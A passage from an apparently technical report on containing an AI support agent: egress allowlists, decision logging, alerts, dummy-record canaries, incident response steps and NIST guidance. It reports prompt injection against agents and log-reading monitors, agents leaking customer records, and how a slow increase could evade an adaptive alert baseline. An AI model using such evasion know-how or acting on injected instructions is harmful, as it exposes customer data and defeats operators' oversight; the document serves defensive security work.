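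On 11 March, another AI agent that could log in to all nine machines ran an audit and found four high-severity problems on three of them. Two were credentials in shell start-up files, and two were credential files that any program on the machine could read. The company fixed all four the same day. Four medium-severity findings about scattered configuration files remained open.

These findings are believable and useful, partly because they embarrass the company that published them. The support team can copy the audit by searching the agent's files, environment variables and container image for credentials. The search should find only the pod's short-lived identity token. An ordinary scanning program can do this, so their company doesn't need a second agent with access to every machine. Maiti calls such an agent the most valuable target in the fleet.

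The study provides much less evidence on whether the four layers work. The abstract presents them as deployed, but a later section describes Kubernetes with sandboxes, credential proxies and allowlists for each pod as the "current migration target". On the newest machines in use, only DNS filtering limited outgoing traffic. The audit therefore tested how the company stored its credentials, not whether an allowlist could stop a leak.

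Maiti describes 90 days of progressive hardening, but the dated stages span only 34 days, from 3 February to 9 March. The last stage came two days before the audit. The rest of the period may have come before the first stage, though Maiti gives no results from it.

Maiti also claims direct mitigation for nine of the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers attacked six agents. He matched defences to cases without repeating the attacks. One of the nine is a case of agents helping each other, which his table marks as needing no defence. Another is the disclosure of 124 email records to a stranger, for which he lists the network allowlist as one of the defences. But the agent sent those records in its reply, and the planned allowlists include Slack and Telegram, which would leave a similar route open.

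The evidence comes from one company and has no comparison group, and its author designed the defences. A fair test would send the same marked records and hostile messages to agents with and without the allowlists, then count the leaks and finished tasks in each group.

### What others have measured

Most published evidence has similar gaps.

| Work | What was measured | On what | By whom | What is missing |
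|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection Escrow | 36 bypass checks; 4.3 ms median delay | One machine | Gopalakrishna, its designer | Other testers, larger clusters, useful tasks |
| Omega | Five kinds of attack; correct tool calls | Mock tools; one model for the attacks | Bodea and colleagues, its designers | Ordinary tasks under the policy; messages between agents |
| Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement | Security failures and finished work on 71 tasks | Mock Jira and ServiceNow; four models | Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda, which has a production version | Real services; human checks of the task grades |
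| CaMeL | Attacks and finished tasks | AgentDojo's simulated offices, banks and chats | Its developers and makers of rival systems | Live use; requests that come from strangers |
| FIDES | Attacks and finished tasks | AgentDojo | Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, its designers | Labels written without knowing the attacks |
| *Caging the Agents* | Findings of one audit | Nine agents at one company | Maiti, its designer | Comparison group; any test of the allowlists |
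| *Agents of Chaos* | Eleven failures during two weeks of attacks | Six agents with wide freedom | Shapira and colleagues, outside researchers | Leak rates; the same agents behind a network policy |
| Kubernetes reference design | Nothing yet | A design on paper | Podala Narasimha | Attack success, delay and approvals |
| Network control of agents | Nothing yet | A design on paper | Tran and colleagues | A working system; error rates for its judgements |

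In most rows, the designers tested their own system and could tune it to the attacks they chose. The results may still be right, and rival researchers also found that attacks rarely succeed against CaMeL. Together, the studies give good reason to think that fixed rules outside the model stop the attacks they were written for.

None of these studies compared an agent doing real work for a company with and without a default-deny network policy, so the support team can't predict its own leak rate or the share of tickets it will lose from their results. Its 300 hostile tickets and 200 replayed ones would be a small test, but they would test its own rules, tools and model, which none of the published figures cover.

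## Monitor, respond and keep the policy current

A test run checks the policy only as it stood that day. Afterwards, a developer may add a tool, the model provider may replace the model, or an attacker may try something the testers didn't think of. To notice such changes, the support agent's operators need a record of each control's decisions. They also need a rehearsed way to stop the agent and a routine for removing unused rules.

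### What to log for each decision

The gateway should write an entry for every request it allows or refuses, and the network plugin should write one for every connection it drops. For the refund request in the double-charge ticket, the gateway's entry could look like this:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and trace number | 14:02:07, with a random number for the ticket | Which events belong together |
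| Agent | Support agent, with its container image and model version | Whether a fault began with an update |
| Requesting user | Customer C-1042, from the ticket's token | Whose authority the agent was using |
| Tool call | `request_refund`, charge number, reason code | What the agent tried to do |
| Destination | Billing agent | Where the data went |
| Data label | C-1042 and staff; untrusted | What the session had read by then |
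| Rule | Refunds for the ticket's customer, policy version 41 | Which rule to correct |
| Outcome | Allowed | Whether the action went ahead |

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices, written with the security agencies NSA and CISA, for incidents in which agents act without instruction. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include keeping records of rejected tool calls as well as completed ones. A run of rejected calls may be the only sign that someone is looking for a gap in the controls.

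Handling the double-charge ticket takes 11 requests through the gateway, six of them to the model. If every ticket took that many, the gateway would write 5,500 log entries a day. At 1 KB each, they would take up about 2 GB a year, which costs little to store.

### Join the records into one trace

When a ticket arrives, the company's token service can put a random trace number in the ticket's token. The gateway copies the number into each log entry and into a header on each request it forwards. The billing agent records the same number and passes it to the payment system. Because the model never supplies the number, injected text can't make one ticket's actions look like another's. OpenTelemetry has a format for these trace numbers.

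The network plugin's entries and the DNS logs have no trace number, so investigators have to match them by pod and time. If one pod handled all 500 tickets, arriving at random through the day and taking 15 seconds each, about one in six would overlap with another, and investigators could not reliably tell those apart by pod and time. Running each ticket in its own pod avoids this problem, provided the network plugin enforces policy on such pods.

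### Keep the logs from becoming a leak

Investigators sometimes need the messages themselves, for example to find the page that contained an injected instruction. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records as evidence and protecting the sensitive information in them (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

The support team can reduce the conflict by keeping two stores. The decision log holds the fields in the table for a year or more. The content store holds prompts, replies and tool results for 14 days, so it never covers more than about 7,000 tickets. Software masks passwords and keys before writing to either store. The team can keep the contents of tickets that trigger a serious alert for a year. If 2 per cent do, that is 3,650 tickets instead of 182,500.

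The drawback is that if a theft goes unnoticed for two weeks, the message contents will be gone, although the decision log will still show which customers' records the agent read. Such delays are common. The Drift intruder took customers' data about five months after first breaking in. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) cites detection and notification delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months as a reason to keep logs for longer. Parnes co-founded a security company, but the argument doesn't depend on buying anything. Google Cloud's default 30-day retention for flow logs would be too short in all three cases.

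Both stores belong in a separate cloud account, where the gateway can add entries but neither the agent nor the gateway can change or delete them. Because this makes it hard to erase a customer's data on request, the team can encrypt each ticket's contents with a separate key and destroy that key when the contents should be erased.

A language model that reads the logs to look for attacks is vulnerable to prompt injection, since the logs contain tickets written by strangers. The US agencies advise treating the output under review as a possible attack on the monitor. A monitoring model should therefore have no tools and return only answers from a fixed list.

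### Signals that deserve an alert

Some events never happen in legitimate work and should trigger an alert the first time they occur, while others happen every day and matter only when their number changes.

| Signal | Normal level | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's pod reaches anything except DNS and the gateway | None | Suspend every copy of the agent |
| The lookup service returns a dummy customer's record | None | Suspend every copy of the agent |
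| The agent asks for a customer other than the ticket's | Close to none | End that session; give the ticket to a colleague |
| The script container tries to open a connection | Close to none | End that session; give the ticket to a colleague |
| The gateway refuses a reply because the session is staff-only | About 50 a day | Hold the reply for review |
| Replies or customer lookups reach their daily caps of 5 MB and 750 | About 2 MB and 500 lookups a day, well below the caps | Refuse the rest until someone raises the cap |

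The first two signals mean that a control has failed, while the next two show a control working. A refusal should end only the session that caused it, because an outsider can trigger refusals by sending hostile tickets. If five refusals suspended the whole agent, five such tickets could shut down the support desk.

The right response to a new destination depends on which component is contacting it. The agent's attempts to contact one are refused. If the gateway or the billing agent starts contacting a new host, someone has probably changed a rule, and the operators should be able to find the change and who made it.

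Dummy customer records make good alarms in the live database as well as in tests. Dummy customers never open tickets, so the agent should never read their records. If the team hid 200 dummy records among the 200,000 real ones, a thief copying records at random would have a 63 per cent chance of reading at least one dummy within 1,000 records and 95 per cent within 3,000.

Volume alerts produce more false alarms. Suppose the team sets each alert at the highest daily value in a 30-day baseline. If the days are alike, the next day has a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding all 30, so 20 such alerts would produce about two false alarms every three days. The team should keep only a few volume alerts and measure per ticket where possible, since a busy day changes the number of tickets but not the size of a typical reply.

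Alerts should also total the actions of all copies of the agent. Chris Webber of Teleport, which sells access controls for agents, points out in Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security* that actions can be harmful together even when each one is authorised. Ten copies making 100 lookups each would look ordinary individually, but their total of 1,000 would exceed the daily cap of 750.

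### The SANS and AWS guidance

The fullest published advice on monitoring and containing agents in the cloud is the SANS and AWS guidance of September 2026. Besides the 30-day baseline, it proposes a measure called "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before a control contains it. It also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent that crosses a threshold without waiting for a person to confirm. Containment then acts on four layers at once, according to Help Net Security:

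- **Identity:** revoke credentials and suspend sessions.
- **Network:** block egress.
- **Tools:** disable tool access and freeze the agent's state.
- **Data:** restrict access and increase logging.

AWS adds that some behaviour calls for immediate containment and some for human judgement. Under its guidance, high-impact actions go to a person regardless of the system's confidence level. For the support agent, these would include refunds above a set amount.

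The evidence is thin. Neither account of the guidance reports a test of the 30-day period against, say, 15 or 60 days, or a measurement of how quickly the four layers contain a real agent. The figures they cite concern AI adoption and the cost of breaches. Gee Rittenhouse, one of the two lead authors, runs the AWS security products that the company's post promotes for this work. The other, Eric Johnson, is a fellow at SANS. The advice therefore depends on its reasoning, most of which is sound, because acting on several layers leaves other protections in place if one fails.

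The exception is AWS's recommendation of "living baselines" that adapt as agents evolve. Suppose an alert fires when daily volume exceeds 1.5 times the average of the previous 30 days. A thief who raised the volume by 1 per cent a day would double it in 70 days without setting off the alert, because the average would rise too. An adaptive baseline therefore also needs a fixed cap, and the rule's owner should approve any increase in it.

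### Why an alert comes too late

At 10 MB a second, an agent with unrestricted access could send out the entire 200 MB customer table in 20 seconds. Someone who reads an alert after a minute would be 40 seconds too late. An automatic breaker that totals traffic every ten seconds would still let out up to 100,000 records before its first count. Intruders can be almost as quick. The newsletter Resilient Cyber (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike recorded a breakout time of 27 seconds, the time an intruder took to move from the first compromised system to another.

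Protection therefore has to come mainly from blocking in advance. The customer check limits a ticket to one record. If that check failed, the cap would stop the agent after 750 lookups. Those records total 750 KB, which would take less than a tenth of a second to send at 10 MB a second. That is too fast for an alert to prevent the loss, but the cap would limit it to 750 records instead of 200,000.

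Alerts are still useful against slow theft. A thief who took 750 records a day would probably read a dummy record within four days, before copying 2 per cent of the table. Alerts also show that a control has failed, so the company can repair it before someone else finds the same gap.

### Respond in order

When an alert shows that a control has failed, the operators should take five steps.

1. **Cut egress.** The gateway refuses every request from the support agent's identity and closes its open connections. An operator also removes the label `app: support-agent` from the running pods. The `default-deny` policy still selects them, but the policies that allowed traffic no longer do.
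2. **Revoke credentials.** The token service stops issuing tickets' tokens, and the services reject those already issued. On AWS, temporary credentials work until they expire, so the operators attach a policy to the agent's role that denies everything.
3. **Stop the agent.** Kubernetes starts replacements for the pods that lost their label, so the operators set the number of copies to zero. Staff take over the tickets.
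4. **Preserve evidence.** The isolated pods are still running, and deleting them would destroy their files and message lists. The operators copy these first, along with the container image, the policy version and the logs.
5. **Trace onward agents.** The trace numbers show which requests reached the billing agent and which refunds followed. The operators pause any agent that received a message from the affected sessions or read the same tampered page.

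A script can run the first three steps almost together, in line with the four-layer advice. The order matters when a person works by hand or one step fails. Cutting the agent's egress usually comes first because it stops data that is leaving now. But if an attacker has already copied a credential and is using it from elsewhere, as in the Drift case, cutting egress won't stop them, so revoking the credential should come first.

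Speed at the second step depends on preparation. AWS's incident responders warned the NIST workshop that service accounts, API keys and tokens created for AI systems never appear in the asset lists responders use, so responders have no way to revoke access (AWS, 2026). The support agent's inventory should therefore record how to revoke each credential and who can do it.

Other workshop participants explained why the last two steps need care (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). A model can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident and have to rely on the data they saved. Isolating one machine may also fail to stop an agent that acts through connected services.

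The US agencies advise that, before restarting, operators rebuild from verified copies and check that the monitors, allowlists, shutdown controls and permission limits work. They also suggest replaying the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it. The support team can add the hostile ticket to its permanent tests. It should also rehearse the five steps twice a year and time each one, because a revocation that takes an hour in a drill is unlikely to be faster during a real incident at night.

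### Rules that outlive their purpose

A policy usually loosens over time because adding a rule fixes a visible fault, while removing one has no visible benefit. If the support team added two temporary exceptions a month and removed none, it would have 24 after a year. If each exception expired after 30 days, about two would be open at any time.

Every rule therefore needs an owner, a reason and an expiry date. Operators can store them with the rule:

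```yaml
metadata:
  name: allow-currency-service
  annotations:
    owner: finance-team
    reason: exchange rates for foreign refunds
    expires: "2027-01-31"
```

Kubernetes stores these notes but does not act on them, so a daily job has to read the dates. The job should delete temporary exceptions when they expire. For a permanent rule, such as the one for the model endpoint, it should warn the owner two weeks before the date and then tell the security team, because deleting the rule would stop all ticket processing.

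Every quarter, the team can compare the rules with the traffic and look for three things:

- **Rules without traffic.** The agent handles about 45,000 tickets in 90 days. If none of them used a rule, the true rate of use is probably below 1 in 15,000, so removing the rule would affect at most about one ticket a month.
- **Refusals without an explanation.** Each repeated refusal needs a narrower rule, a change to the agent or a note of why the connection stays forbidden.
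- **Rules wider than their traffic.** If a rule allows every path on a host and the agent uses two, the owner should cut it to those two.

Some changes can't wait for the quarterly review. A new tool needs a registry entry and a rule before the team makes it available to the agent. A new model, prompt or harness version can change what the agent attempts, so the team should rerun the hostile tickets and the replayed ones before release. The team should also specify an exact model version in its requests where the provider allows this, because otherwise the model may change without the team deciding to change it.

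Human approval also becomes less reliable over time. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, the NIST blog post *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) warns that people who face frequent approval requests may start accepting them by reflex, as they do with repeated login prompts on their phones. Resilient Cyber reports Anthropic research in which experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more than 40 per cent of the time. That may reflect earned trust as well as fatigue, but either way nobody checked the individual actions.

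The support team can measure how often reviewers miss a leak by planting one reply a day, containing a dummy customer's details, among the 50 held replies that staff review. If the reviewers catch all 30 in a month, they probably miss fewer than about one in ten. If they miss several, the remedy is to send them fewer approval requests. NIST's post suggests a pre-approved "flight plan" that limits what an agent may do, so that people decide only on actions outside it.

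### The status of NIST's initiative

Auditors normally compare a company's controls with a published standard, but there is no finished standard for agents yet. NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It covers voluntary guidelines to support industry-written standards, work on open protocols for agents, and research into agent identity and security testing (NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026)).

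Work on identity has advanced furthest. NIST's concept paper on the subject drew more than 600 responses. In October, Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). An agent should have its own identity and minimal, temporary, revocable access, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions (Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every principle. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come.

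Other NIST work is at earlier stages or covers only part of the problem. NIST lists security controls for single agents and groups of agents only as proposed use cases. It plans to update its guidance on incident response and log management, but the plan sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk. Its guidelines on protecting access tokens are final (NIST, 2026), but they cover tokens in general.

The ten incident practices are complete, voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Their definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection, because it counts those as instructed. If an injected ticket made the support agent leak a record, the company would handle the leak as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If the agent renewed a subscription without being asked, that could count as a control incident,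 so the company's incident form needs room for both kinds.

A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, so a search for "AI agent" alone may miss the newer documents.

### What an auditor should ask to see

Without a standard to certify against, an auditor has to judge the evidence directly.

| Ask to see | Answer that should worry the auditor |
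|---|---|
| The inventory, and the last search for unregistered agents | Nobody has searched since launch |
| The rules loaded in the running cluster, with owners and expiry dates | A copy from the code repository, or rules past their date |
| The agent's permissions beside the ones it used | Permissions that nobody can explain |
| Log entries from the last tests of forbidden connections | Tests of permitted connections only |
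| Tests run since the last change of model, prompt or tool | Results from an earlier version |
| One ticket traced from arrival to reply, including the billing agent's part | Records that nobody can join |
| An attempt to delete a log entry with the agent's credentials | The deletion succeeds |
| Who can read the content store, and who has read it | A whole department, or no record of reads |
| The results of planted approval requests | Nobody has planted any |
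| Times from the last response drill | A written plan that nobody has rehearsed |
| The name of the person who accepted the remaining risk | The team assumed that somebody had |

The last row matters because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against giving agents sensitive tasks at all, and the support agent's work is sensitive. The auditor should choose the ticket to trace, preferably one in which the gateway refused something. If the support team chose, it could prepare one good example in advance, whereas it can trace an arbitrary ticket only if the logging works every day.
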